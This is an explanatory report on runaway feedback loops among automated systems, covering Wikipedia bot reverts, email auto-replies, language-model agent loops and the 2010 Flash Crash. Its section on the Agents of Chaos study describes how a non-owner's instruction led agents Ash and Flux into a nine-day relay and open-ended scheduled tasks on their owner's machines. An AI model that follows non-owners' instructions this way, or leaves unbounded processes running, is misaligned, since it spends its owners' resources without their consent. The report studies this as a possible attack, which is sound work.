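The newer data also include 2013, when a huge one-off clean-up of language links added many routine reverts and so lowered the share that were fights. On English Wikipedia, that year accounts for 99,694 of 244,793 reverts. Even if none of the suspected fights happened in 2013, leaving the year out would raise their share only from 0.9 to 1.5 per cent. Geiger and Halfaker therefore have the stronger case on how often bots fight. The earlier study's finding that bots following two well-meant rules can undo each other's work for years still stands.

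### Bot approval and the move to Wikidata

Bot owners did have some formal coordination, at least on English Wikipedia, which has had a Bot Approvals Group in some form since 2004. An owner must describe a specific task and get the group's permission before the bot may edit articles. Owners must also answer later complaints, and the group can withdraw its approval if they don't. If a bot malfunctions, any administrator can step in and temporarily block it.

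Reviewers who approve each bot's task separately can't reliably detect a loop that needs two bots. AnomieBOT and CyberBot II both had approval. So did Cydebot and RussBot, which moved articles about Super NES games back and forth between two categories in 2009. Editors had decided to rename the category, and an administrator set Cydebot to move the articles but forgot to update the page that RussBot relied on. RussBot kept moving the articles back until its developer noticed and removed the outdated instruction. Both bots were doing their approved jobs, and reviewers could hardly have foreseen the administrator's mistake.

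Wikipedia therefore depended on people noticing a loop and talking to each other. This was easy when they agreed on the goal, but disagreements sometimes took a long time to settle. Mathbot's lists also linked to redirects, and other bots kept "correcting" those links. Mathbot's developer defended the links, and the argument ran for two months and 17,500 words before editors agreed to keep separate lists for the mathematicians' own use.

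Wikipedians had already identified and resolved every genuine bot fight that Geiger and Halfaker found, but 962 reverts that looked like possible conflict remained unclassified. Detection could also be slow. Nobody acted on the Mathbot loop for over two years, perhaps because it did so little harm.

The largest source of reverts disappeared for a different reason, a change in how Wikipedia linked its language editions. Until 2013 each edition stored its own links to every other edition in the text of the article. If 50 editions had an article on Japan, each needed 49 links, and renaming the article in one edition meant correcting the link in the other 49. Dozens of bots did this work, and they sometimes reversed each other's edits as people changed titles back and forth. Wikidata, a shared database, replaced these lists with one central record for each topic, so a renaming required only one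 change.

Someone still had to delete the old links. In February 2013, Adam Shoreland, who worked for Wikimedia Deutschland, proposed that his Addbot do it, and the English approvals group agreed within days. Between 5 and 25 March, Addbot undid 146,614 contributions by other bots. It was removing links that no longer had a purpose, with permission from many language communities, but counted by hashes alone, this would be the biggest bot attack in Wikipedia's history.

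Reverts between bots on English articles fell from 99,694 in 2013 to 13,245 in 2016. Tsvetkova and colleagues believed the conflict they had observed ended with the move to Wikidata. The move removed the duplicate records the link bots had been maintaining, so no one had to teach the bots to coordinate.

### Programs that reply to replies

Email programs have fallen into similar loops without editing a shared page. Suppose two colleagues go on holiday, and each sets up a program that answers every incoming message with an out-of-office notice. Before leaving, one of them emails the other. The recipient's program answers the email, the sender's program answers that reply, and the notices go back and forth until a mailbox fills up or one of the colleagues returns. Each notice triggers exactly one more, so the gain is again one.

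The number of messages grows exponentially if each one triggers more than one reply, which programmers call "sorcerer's apprentice mode". If each message triggers two replies, the tenth round contains 1,024 messages and the twentieth more than a million.

The standard advice on preventing both problems appears in Moore (2004), *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail*, an Internet standards document also known as RFC 3834. Its basic rule is that an automatic responder must not blindly answer every message. The more specific conventions include these:

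- Automatic replies should carry a label, "Auto-Submitted: auto-replied", in the part of the message that mail programs read. Responders should not answer any message whose label says a program sent it.
- An out-of-office program should not send the same notice to the same person more than once in several days, with seven days as the recommended default.
- It should answer only if the message names its owner as a recipient. This stops it from replying to most mailing-list traffic.
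- A responder must not reply to a message with an empty return address.
- An automatic reply should normally go to one recipient, which limits the danger of multiplication.

The seven-day rule ends the holiday loop almost at once. The recipient's program sends its notice, the sender's program replies with its own, and the recipient's program sends nothing more because it has already written to that address. This works even if only one of the two programs follows the rule, just as a price cap set by either bookseller would have stopped both. The label, by contrast, helps only if one program writes it and the other checks for it.

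Moore also warns that senders can easily forge return addresses, so an outsider can direct automatic replies at someone who never wrote. In 2024, researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security described a related weakness in network services that answer one error message with another. An attacker can make two such services answer each other indefinitely by sending one of them a single message that appears to come from the other. As with email, the loop ends if one side stops answering errors with errors.

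### Two language-model agents told to keep talking

An endless exchange is easy to explain when bots follow a fixed rule such as "answer every message". A language-model agent can choose not to reply, so it could in principle end a pointless conversation. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would end one.

Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to provoke failures in a small group of agents. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine and had email, file storage and access to Discord, a group-chat service. Each also had an owner who controlled its settings. Two agents, Ash and Flux, ran on Kimi K2.5, a language model developed in China.

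The looping test followed a false alarm. Ash and Flux appeared to be answering each other without end, and the worried owner took Flux down. It then emerged that a person had been stepping in every few messages and prompting them to write more, so the agents had not been in a true loop. The researchers decided to try to create one deliberately. A person who was not the agents' owner made four attempts:

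1. **Watching files.** The person asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash found one recent change, waited about three minutes, reported that the files were stable and stopped.
2. **Watching a file that the checks would alter.** The person asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and to monitor that same file. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. Asked about doing the same for ten files, it listed problems such as wasted resources, but left the existing programs running.
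3. **A conversation.** The person asked Ash to contact Flux and compare notes on their projects. Flux began treating its own earlier messages as the work of a second copy of itself, and posted its source code to compare with the supposed twin. After about six minutes it resolved the confusion and ended the exchange.
4. **A relay.** The person told each agent to answer every message from the other with a comment and a new question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and had used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, when the researchers wrote it up.

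The nine-day exchange was not spontaneous, because the agents had been instructed to answer every message with another that contained a question. This fixes the gain at one, meaning each message produces one more. The conversation without that instruction ended in six minutes and is better evidence of what the agents do when left to themselves.

Neither agent in the relay took nine days of messages as a reason to stop, or to ask whether the person still wanted them to continue. As the exchange went on, they designed a procedure for coordinating their work, and Flux set up a scheduled task to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely. One instruction from a person who did not own the agents had thus committed the owner's computers to open-ended work, which Shapira and colleagues regard as a possible form of attack.

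The relay's sixty thousand tokens were a small expense, equal to roughly 45,000 English words, or about 5,000 words a day. A coding assistant tested in *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used about 142,000 tokens on average to inspect a single software project, usually in about two minutes. The relay might have become expensive if the agents had posted every few seconds, or if there had been thousands of such pairs. We cannot infer how often such loops arise in ordinary use from one pair of agents that was told to keep going.

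### Agent software with no guaranteed end

Hou and colleagues approached the question from the code. They collected 6,549 publicly available projects that use language-model agents, all written in the programming language Python, and built a tool called IAL-Scan to search them for "infinite agentic loops". The tool reads a program without running it and works in four steps:

1. It translates the code into a common description of model calls, uses of software tools, handovers between agents and stopping rules.
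2. It draws these as a network and looks for any path that leads back to its own starting point.
3. It keeps the circular paths that can repeatedly call a model, do other costly work or add to stored text.
4. It checks whether a firm limit, such as a maximum number of turns, applies to the whole path.

This produced 340 candidates. A language model filtered them down to 74, and the researchers reviewed those by hand, confirming 68 in 47 projects. The other six had limits that the tool had missed.

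A loop counts as infinite here if nothing guarantees that it will stop, even if it usually does. For example, one of NVIDIA's sample assistants calls a model and, if the answer is empty, adds the instruction "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and tries again, with no limit on the number of attempts. Normally the model will soon give a usable answer. If it keeps failing, the program keeps making calls that cost money.

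Most of the 68 cases involved one program repeating its own steps, such as retrying a failed request (17 cases) or calling tools again and again (16). Fourteen were conversations among several agents with no limit on turns, the arrangement closest to that of Ash and Flux. All 68 are cases of code that could loop, not observed incidents of programs running away.

The study also does not measure precisely how common the fault is. The affected projects are 0.7 per cent of the collection, but the tool misses some cases. The researchers found seven more genuine loops when they checked the additional warnings from two other detection methods. The language-model filter was also inconsistent, keeping 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed cases in three runs on the same candidates.

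A loop that makes one call per round can still become steadily more expensive. Many agents send the whole conversation back to the model every time, along with whatever the last round added. If the conversation starts at h tokens and grows by m each round, the model has to read this many tokens over n rounds:

total = n · h + m · n(n − 1)/2

With h at 1,000 and m at 500, ten rounds require 32,500 tokens and a hundred rounds require 2,575,000, about 79 times as many. Hou and colleagues found growing text of this kind in 19 of the 68 cases. The conversation may eventually exceed the amount of text the model can accept, which could make the loop fail and stop.

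### Turn limits and loop detection

The simplest protection is a limit on how many turns or steps an agent can take. Most common toolkits for building agents let developers set one, and some have one by default. All 68 confirmed cases lacked an effective limit. Developers can leave the limit out, switch it off or attach it to the wrong part of the program. Suppose one agent writes a draft in at most ten turns and another checks it, sending it back whenever it falls short. The ten-turn limit applies to each draft separately, so the number of drafts is unlimited. Hou and colleagues therefore want toolkits to limit the whole loop by default.

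Even a well-placed limit can stop a loop at the wrong time. Shrivastava (2026) observes in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* that loops between language-model agents almost always end after a fixed number of rounds, whether or not the answer is still improving. This wastes money on unnecessary rounds for easy tasks and may end hard ones too soon.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes several ways to detect a loop before it reaches a hard limit, which the guide recommends using as a safety net. A program can hash an agent's recent actions and their results and compare the hash with earlier ones. It can also measure how similar consecutive actions are in meaning, or check for progress towards the goal. When it detects a loop, it can suggest a different approach to the agent, block the repeated action, return to an earlier point or ask a person for help.

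These methods would have worked unevenly on the cases above. Matching hashes would have caught Mathbot and FrescoBot, since they kept restoring identical text. It would also have falsely flagged Xqbot and DarknessBot, whose correct edits looked like reversals. Ash and Flux would probably have escaped detection because their messages kept changing, and a progress check might have counted their new coordination procedure as useful work. A limit of 50 turns would have stopped them without evaluating their messages.

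## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices fell by 5 to 6 per cent in under five minutes and recovered most of the loss over the next fifteen. No economic news explained either move. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin point out in *The Flash Crash* (2016) that anyone who looked only at the day's opening and closing prices would have missed the episode.

Eisen worked out both booksellers' rules from a few days of prices, but nobody has done the same for the Flash Crash. More than 15,000 accounts traded the contract at its centre, many through programs whose owners keep the code secret. Investigators largely agree on what happened and when, but they disagree about the cause.

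### The E-mini and its traders

A future is a contract to buy or sell something at an agreed price on a later date. The E-mini is a future on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and it settles in cash rather than shares. One contract was worth $50 times the index, or about $56,000 that afternoon. Investors use it to bet on the whole market or to hedge. If a fund that owns shares sells E-minis and the market falls, its profit on the contracts offsets part of its loss on the shares.

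The E-mini trades electronically on an exchange in Chicago run by CME Group. The exchange's computer keeps an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell at each price, and matches buyers with sellers anonymously. Share prices in New York tend to follow the E-mini within milliseconds.

Market makers buy from people who want to sell at once, sell to people who want to buy at once, and try to hold few contracts at any time. High-frequency traders do much the same, using programs that trade far more often. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2010) identified 16 such accounts by their trading patterns. On 6 May these accounts traded over 1.4 million contracts, more than a quarter of the day's volume. Together they rarely held more than 3,000 contracts, so they could pass a large sale along quickly but not absorb it.

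### The afternoon, from 2:32 to 3:08

Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). According to the report, prices were already unusually volatile and liquidity was thinning when a fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. Eastern time to hedge shares it owned. The regulators did not name the company, but Reuters identified it as Waddell & Reed of Kansas, according to *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, an article in the futures trade publication FOW.

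People at the fund decided on the sale and used a program to carry it out. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. Within the previous year, the fund had made a sale at least as large by combining manual trading with several programs that took account of price, time and volume. The first 75,000 contracts of that earlier sale took more than five hours to sell, while the whole sale on 6 May took about twenty minutes.

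High-frequency traders, market makers and arbitrageurs bought some of the first contracts. The arbitrageurs, who profit when two prices that should match differ, bought the cheaper E-minis and sold either the individual shares in the index or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index and trades like a share. Their sales spread the selling pressure from Chicago to the stock market. Between 2:41 and 2:44, E-minis and SPY both fell by about 3 per cent, and by then the high-frequency traders were selling too.

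High-frequency traders then began "hot potato" trading, rapidly buying contracts and reselling them to one another. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of the total, but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with, according to regulators' figures in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. By 2:45:28 standing offers to buy had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day.

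Kirilenko and colleagues give the prices:

| Time | E-mini price | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2:32:00 | 1,127.75 | The fund's sale begins |
| 2:45:27 | 1,070.00, then 1,062.00 | Buy orders run out |
| 2:45:28 | 1,056.00 | The exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | 1,056.75 | Trading resumes |
| 3:06:00 | 1,123.75 | The price is nearly back to its 2:32 level |

A circuit breaker called Stop Logic caused the pause. It halts the market if the next trade would move the price by more than 6 points, and this one would have moved it by 6.5. For five seconds traders could place, change or cancel orders, but not trade. Five seconds after the market reopened, the E-mini began to climb rapidly.

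Many individual shares fell furthest after the E-mini had begun to recover. Some investors had left stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell once a price falls to a chosen level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next order, creating a small feedback loop. Between 2:40 and 3:00, traders made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60 per cent above or below their 2:40 levels. Accenture, a consulting firm, fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and was back at $39.51 by 2:50. Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000 a share. By 3:08 most prices had returned to normal.

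### A toy model of the volume loop

The fund's program measured volume, and its own sales added to volume. In the blog post *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash*, Marron (2010) read the official findings as describing a loop in which selling raised volume and higher volume sped up the selling. Kyle, who co-wrote the Kirilenko study, gave hot-potato trading a larger part in the loop. According to Kyle's slides, *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, the explosion in volume made the program sell faster and probably increased its temporary effect on the price.

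A toy model makes the loop's arithmetic visible. Let V0 be the number of contracts that other traders would exchange each minute in any case, S the number the program sells each minute, and k the number of times that each contract it sells changes hands again. Total volume is then

V = V0 + (1 + k) · S

The program sets S = 0.09 · V. Putting one equation into the other and solving for S gives the steady selling rate:

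S = 0.09 · V0 / (1 − 0.09(1 + k))

The loop gain is 0.09(1 + k), because each extra contract the program sells adds 1 + k contracts to the volume, and the program adds 9 per cent of that to its next minute's sales. The gain reaches one when k is about 10.1. Above that point the formula has no meaningful answer, because each extra sale leads to more than one extra sale in the next minute and selling keeps growing.

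Duffy (2010) testified to the US Senate for CME Group that about 1.6 million E-mini contracts traded between 2 and 3 p.m., an average of about 27,000 a minute. The table is based on the assumptions that V0 is 20,000 contracts a minute and that the program begins with 9 per cent of that.

| Re-trades per contract (k) | Loop gain | Steady selling rate | Contracts a minute | Minutes to sell 75,000 |
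|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.099 · V0 | 1,978 | 38 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.196 · V0 | 3,913 | 20 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.90 · V0 | 18,000 | 10 |
| 11 | 1.08 | none | rising | 8 |

Increasing re-trades from zero to five doubles the selling rate, and increasing them from five to nine more than quadruples it. But the order runs out before the loop reaches its full effect. At k = 9, the program sells its last contract after about ten minutes, while it is still selling fewer than 12,000 a minute. Even with a gain above one, the program would have run out of contracts in eight minutes.

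The model leaves out the price, so it can explain why the program sold faster but not why the market fell. It also treats k as constant, although the heaviest re-trading the regulators describe lasted only about 15 seconds. It assumes that other traders' own business stayed at V0, though many of them were selling too. It also assumes that the program counted its own sales as part of the volume. If the program did not, the gain is 0.09k and the threshold rises to about 11.

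The timing of the real sale is harder to reconcile with the idea that this loop drove the price down. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, or roughly 2,600 a minute. Heavy volume did speed up the program, but it sold fastest after the pause, while the price was rising. It sold the remaining 40,000 contracts in about six minutes, more than double the earlier rate. By then there were more willing buyers. Kirilenko and colleagues looked at what they call fundamental traders, accounts that mainly bought or mainly sold over the day. During the fall, the sellers among them sold over 80,000 contracts on balance and the buyers took only about 50,000. During the rebound the two sides matched, at over 110,000 each.

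### Objections from the exchange and the traders

The day after the official findings appeared, CME Group (2010) argued that the fund's sale was too small to explain the fall. The 75,000 contracts were 1.3 per cent of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9 per cent of the volume while the fund was selling. During the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, the fund accounted for less than 5 per cent of sales. CME Group had an interest in defending a legitimate customer and its own market, which it said had functioned properly, but it also held the trading records.

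The fund's 5 per cent share of volume is weaker evidence against the official account than it appears. If volume doubles in a minute, a program set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume sells only 4.5 per cent of the current minute's. Share of volume also understates the fund's contribution to the pressure on prices, because a contract that high-frequency traders pass among themselves ten times counts as ten sales even though their combined holdings don't change. The fund's 35,000 contracts were over 40 per cent of the net 80,000 that fundamental sellers sold during the fall, so other fundamental sellers accounted for more than half.

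The market data distributor Nanex said in Financial Planning's *Data Firm Blames High-Frequency Traders for Flash Crash* that the fund's trades did not occur near the point where the crash began. Its chief executive, Eric Hunsader, called the fund's program a red herring in Euromoney's *Securities trading*, where several market participants also said that the sale was not the cause. However, FIA Principal Traders Group (2010), an industry association, welcomed the regulators' work as a thorough analysis.

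Nanex also claimed that the fund never placed an order that would trade immediately. Two finance researchers, Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, obtained the fund's own trading data, which contradicted this. The 2017 version of *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, reports that Menkveld and Yueshen found half of the orders were market orders, which trade at once at the best price available, and half were limit orders, which specify a price and may have to wait. This weakens Nanex's account of how the fund sold but does not settle how much the selling mattered.

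### What the high-frequency traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues had the best data on who traded with whom. For every E-mini transaction from 3 to 6 May, they had the time to the nearest second, the accounts on both sides, and the side that started the trade. They did not have data on orders that were cancelled or never filled.

Their 2010 version concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made the volatility worse. The 2017 version found that these traders' pattern of buying and selling did not change as prices fell, but it drew no conclusions about cause because prices and traders' holdings influence each other.

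The test behind this finding compares each second's change in the traders' holdings with the price changes in that second and the 20 seconds before it. Almost none of these relationships differed measurably between the fall and the previous three days for high-frequency traders, but several did for market makers. The fall lasted only about 800 seconds, so the test could have missed a brief change.

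High-frequency traders did not particularly steady prices even in their usual trading. Kirilenko and colleagues studied the last 100 contracts traded before each drop in the highest price buyers were offering from 3 to 5 May. High-frequency traders initiated 55 per cent of the selling in those contracts, compared with 34 per cent overall. They tended to take the last orders available at a good price just before it moved, often at the expense of slower traders who had not yet updated their orders. Shortly before the pause on 6 May, they also sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and prices fell sharply as they did so. Market makers kept the contracts they had bought until trading had resumed.

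These traders could still have contributed to the fall even though their behaviour did not change. Selling 2,000 contracts may have little effect when the order book is full, but a large one when it holds barely a thousand offers to buy. The high-frequency traders also had little capacity to prevent the fall. The published study finds that they and the market makers together never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of the fund's order.

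All four of the study's authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the official account drew on an early version of their analysis. The agreement between the study and the official findings is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

### A loop that runs through the price

Aldrich and colleagues built a simulation in which the feedback comes from price rather than volume. Two high-frequency traders share the market with a third agent, which represents everyone else and trades and places orders at random. The high-frequency traders affect the market only when the price has moved by at least two steps over the last two periods. If it has fallen by that much, one of them sells to every buyer at the best price and then places new orders one step lower. This pushes the price down again, which gives the other the same signal.

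Each run covered about 17 minutes of trading, and a price move of at least 5 per cent in either direction within one minute counted as a crash. The table shows how often crashes happened in 100 runs for each setting. For the second row, Aldrich and colleagues imitated the fund's order by biasing the ordinary traders towards selling.

| Chance that ordinary traders act in a given period | 80% | 70% | 50% | 10% |
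|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a crash, buying and selling balanced | 0% | 11% | 53% | 80% |
| Runs with a crash, extra selling | 2% | 22% | 68% | 92% |

Extra selling raised the risk at every setting, but the risk rose far more when ordinary traders left. This fits the official account, in which a large sell order arrived after buyers had already begun to leave the market.

The simulation shows that such a loop can produce a crash without any news, but not that real programs behaved this way, because the researchers wrote a selling rule that would produce a spiral whenever other traders were scarce. They describe the rule as stylised and accept that other models could reproduce the crash.

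### Broken links and late prices

Arbitrageurs had eased the selling pressure on the E-mini by buying it and selling shares. Menkveld and Yueshen argue that this link between the markets may have broken during the crash. They used the fund's data and snapshots of the order book taken every 25 milliseconds. Aldrich and colleagues report their estimate that normal arbitrage failed at about 2:44:27, a minute before the E-mini hit bottom, and returned at about 2:53:33. If so, the E-mini lost an important group of buyers just before its steepest fall.

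Aldrich and colleagues used finer data, which recorded every change to the ten best prices on each side of the E-mini's order book to the millisecond, and similar records for SPY. They found that SPY orders continued to respond to E-mini price changes within 7 or 8 milliseconds up to the pause, then stopped responding until about 2:55. During the recovery, traders paid up to five index points more for SPY than for the equivalent in E-minis, a gap that arbitrageurs would normally close at once. This is good evidence that the link between the two markets broke, but the researchers' explanation is a guess. They suggest that firms had already bought so many E-minis on the way down that they had reached their risk limits.

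They also found a fault in the public feed of share prices. Almost a fifth of SPY trading that day was off the exchanges, and from 2:42:45 some reports of these trades arrived late. The delay grew to 90 seconds by 2:46:18, when the rules required the trades to be labeled as late. Until then, the feed jumped between the current price and an older, higher one. Programs that could not tell which price was right had a reason to withdraw their orders.

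Accounts differ on what ended the crash. CME Group credits its pause in E-mini trading with giving traders time to place new orders. Aldrich and colleagues say that prices kept falling for about 15 seconds after trading resumed and began to rise only when the faulty reports also stopped. They suggest that the pause may have helped indirectly, by letting firms catch up on late reports. But in the transaction records, the E-mini never fell below its price at the pause and was rising fast within five seconds of reopening. Aldrich and colleagues call their interpretation preliminary, and the late reports may have been just a symptom of frantic trading.

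### Navinder Sarao and spoofing

In 2015, the CFTC and the US Department of Justice accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel before anyone can trade against them, to mislead others about supply or demand. The authorities alleged that Sarao's program placed large offers to sell E-minis a few steps above the best price, typically 600 contracts at each of the fourth to seventh levels of the order book. Other traders would see 2,400 extra contracts for sale and might expect the price to fall.

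Aldrich and colleagues found that, before the crash, buy and sell orders in the order book were roughly balanced at the four best prices, but sell orders far outweighed buy orders at the next six levels. They also saw similar imbalances on several days in late April and early May, when no crash followed.

To estimate the effect on prices, they sampled 34 days between April 2010 and August 2011 and fitted the equation

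r(t) = β0 + β1 · d(t − 1) + error

Here r(t) is the percentage change in price over five seconds, and d(t − 1) is the excess of sell orders over buy orders in the previous five seconds. An extra 2,400 contracts on the sell side at Sarao's usual levels was associated with a price fall of 0.0135 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of one per cent). The E-mini fell by about 500 basis points in the minutes before the pause, about 37,000 times as much. The association between sell orders and price was statistically significant only when the sample included the day of the crash.

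These results make it very unlikely that Sarao's orders pushed the price down directly. They are weaker evidence about a market close to collapse, because they average over 34 mostly ordinary days and an order could have a much larger effect when buyers are scarce. Aldrich and colleagues concede that some programs might have been watching for such imbalances and left the market because of them, a possibility nobody can rule out without the programs' code.

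Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016, but the plea did not establish that his orders caused the crash.

### How far it was an accident between algorithms

Nobody appears to have wanted the crash. The fund had good reason to avoid it, since it sold some 35,000 contracts into the falling market it was trying to hedge against. Sarao's orders were deliberately deceptive and may have helped drive buyers away, but Aldrich and colleagues argue that neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen the result.

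The nervous market was not enough on its own to cause the crash. On 9 August 2011, a day of similar stress, traders sent the exchange more messages than on any previous day, and for much of the afternoon the E-mini followed nearly the same path as on 6 May, yet it did not crash. The most obvious difference is the fund's order, but thousands of other orders also differed, so the cause cannot be isolated by comparing these two days.

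If every other agent's behaviour had stayed fixed, the fund's program would have sold about 9 per cent of a steady volume. The price would probably have slipped, but nothing would have made the selling accelerate. Instead, the E-mini took over 13 minutes to lose its first 58 points and only a second or two to lose the next 14. That pattern suggests a loop with a gain above one, which the exchange's circuit breaker interrupted. The loop probably ran more through falling prices and disappearing buyers than through the volume rule, since the fund's program sold fastest during the recovery.

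The case for an accident between algorithms is strongest for the final 15 seconds, starting at 2:45:13, when a handful of accounts began trading almost 2,000 contracts a second, too fast for people to react. Before that, the crash was a mixture of human and automated decisions. In the first ten minutes, people had time to watch the price and sell or withdraw. The records identify accounts but do not show whether a person or a program made each decision.

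The most important human decision may have been to sell without a price limit. If the fund had set its program to stop once the E-mini was 2 per cent below its starting price, the program would have halted at about 1,105, though other traders could have kept selling.

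## Later market crashes and the circuit breakers meant to stop them

The five-second pause on 6 May 2010 applied only to the E-mini. Trading in individual shares continued, and Accenture sold for one cent about three minutes after the pause ended. US exchanges have since adopted limits that apply to each listed share wherever it trades. Later crashes in government bonds, shares, sterling and cryptocurrency give some idea of what such limits can and cannot do.

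### How the US limits work

The broadest limit is the market-wide circuit breaker, which stops trading in all listed shares when the S&P 500 falls far enough below the previous day's close. FINRA's *Guardrails for Market Volatility*, a guide from the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, describes three triggers. A fall of 7 per cent stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13 per cent stops it for another 15. Neither applies from 3:25 p.m., but a fall of 20 per cent at any time ends trading for the day. If the index closes at 5,000, the next day's triggers are 4,650, 4,350 and 4,000.

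Individual shares also have price bands, under a scheme called Limit Up-Limit Down. The SEC approved it as a pilot in 2012 and made it permanent in 2019. The website of the LULD Plan gives the example of a large company whose shares closed at $25. The bands work like this:

1. A central data processor sets a reference price. This is normally the average price of trades over the last five minutes, but the day starts from the opening price or the last close, here $25.
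2. For a large company, the bands lie 5 per cent either side of the reference price, at $23.75 and $26.25. Nobody may trade outside them.
3. If the lowest price any seller is asking drops to $23.75 and no buyer will pay it, the share enters a "limit state". Traders then have 15 seconds to buy everything on offer at that price, or the sellers can cancel.
4. If any of those offers remain, the share's main exchange declares a pause of at least five minutes, which every other trading venue must observe.
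5. The exchange reopens trading with an auction, which gathers orders and matches them at one price.

Most smaller companies have price bands of 10 per cent. If these rules had existed in 2010 and Accenture's five-minute average price had been about $40, nobody could have sold its shares below $38.

The bands move with the market, because the processor updates the reference price whenever the average has shifted by at least 1 per cent. If the average in the example falls to $24.60, the lower band drops to $23.37. The bands therefore limit only how fast a price can fall, so a share that fell steadily by 1 per cent a minute would lose 45 per cent of its value in an hour without touching its lower band.

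*"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, a 2017 paper by SEC economists Moise and Flaherty, compared the bands with the simpler single-share breakers that exchanges introduced in June 2010. Pauses became rarer in large companies' shares and more frequent in the rest. Exchanges cancelled at least as many trades as before, although one of the scheme's aims was to reduce clearly mistaken trades. After a pause, prices tended to return to within the bands that applied before it, which suggests that many pauses came from a brief shortage of buyers or sellers and not from news. The recoveries do not prove that the pauses helped, since prices can also recover while trading continues.

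### Treasury bonds, 15 October 2014

The market for US government bonds had such a recovery on 15 October 2014. At 9:33 a.m., the yield on the ten-year Treasury note began to fall from 2.02 per cent, reaching 1.86 per cent just over six minutes later. Within another five minutes it had risen back to 1.99 per cent. A bond's price rises when its yield falls, and this drop corresponds to a price rise of about 1.4 per cent.

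That was very unusual for the ten-year note, though it would be ordinary for a share. The yield moved within a 37-basis-point range that day. It had covered a wider range on only three days since 1998, all after major policy news.

The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015), a report by staff from five US agencies, examined trading records from a sharp swing in Treasury yields and found no single cause. Weak retail sales figures had come out at 8:30, an hour before the swing. They would normally have lowered the yield by about 2 basis points, but it fell by 11 in 25 minutes. By the time of the swing, standing orders were at about a fifth of their usual level, while trading volume was six to ten times the average. Banks had widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, and for a while they offered few or no bonds. Fast trading firms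 kept this gap narrow but offered smaller quantities.

These conditions would strengthen any feedback loop that ran through prices, but the agencies did not establish that such a loop drove the swing. Traders' overall positions changed little during those 12 minutes, so a large investor rushing to buy is an unlikely explanation. Some market participants suggested that dealers had to buy bonds as prices rose to hedge their options, which would create a feedback loop, but the evidence was anecdotal.

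The futures exchange had circuit breakers, but the electronic platforms for the bonds themselves had none. Trading continued on both throughout, and the price still reversed. This weakens the inference that the 2010 pause must have ended the Flash Crash because prices recovered soon after the pause.

### US shares, 24 August 2015

The new limits faced a harder test on 24 August 2015. According to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), the E-mini fell 5 per cent, its daily limit, before the stock market opened. SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, opened 5.2 per cent down at 9:30 and was down 7.8 per cent by 9:35. By 9:40 it had risen above its opening price.

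SPY fell by more than the 7 per cent that triggers a market-wide halt, but no halt followed. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces the SEC staff's main findings, explains why. The rule uses the official S&P 500 index, which takes each share's price from its main exchange. The New York Stock Exchange opens partly by hand, and by 9:35 it had opened trading in only 38 per cent of its companies in the index. For the others, the index still used Friday's closing prices, so it showed a fall of only 5.2 per cent.

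The bands on individual securities, by contrast, triggered 1,278 halts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold a basket of assets and trade like a share. About 80 per cent of exchange-traded products had no halts.

Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket, but they cannot do this safely if many shares in the basket have not opened or the fund itself may stop trading. Late openings do not fully explain the price swings, because a fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 also swung violently although all the Nasdaq-listed shares opened on time.

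In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, two other SEC economists, Gerig and Murphy (2016), compared the funds that paused with those that didn't. The quarter of funds with the largest jumps in volume were seven times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest, and the quarter that lost the most liquidity were five times as likely as the quarter that lost the least. Most first pauses came in the opening 15 minutes, when the bands were twice their normal width. Opening bands are now half as wide as they were then, so similar price swings would reach them sooner.

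The best evidence on whether halts made pricing worse comes from three funds tracking the S&P 500. The consultancy Cornerstone Research compared them in the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017). Two funds traded without a halt, and the gap between their buying and selling prices was about six times its usual size. Trading in the third halted twice, and between the halts its gap exceeded 250 times the average. For E-mini futures on the same index, the gap was only about 50 per cent wider than usual.

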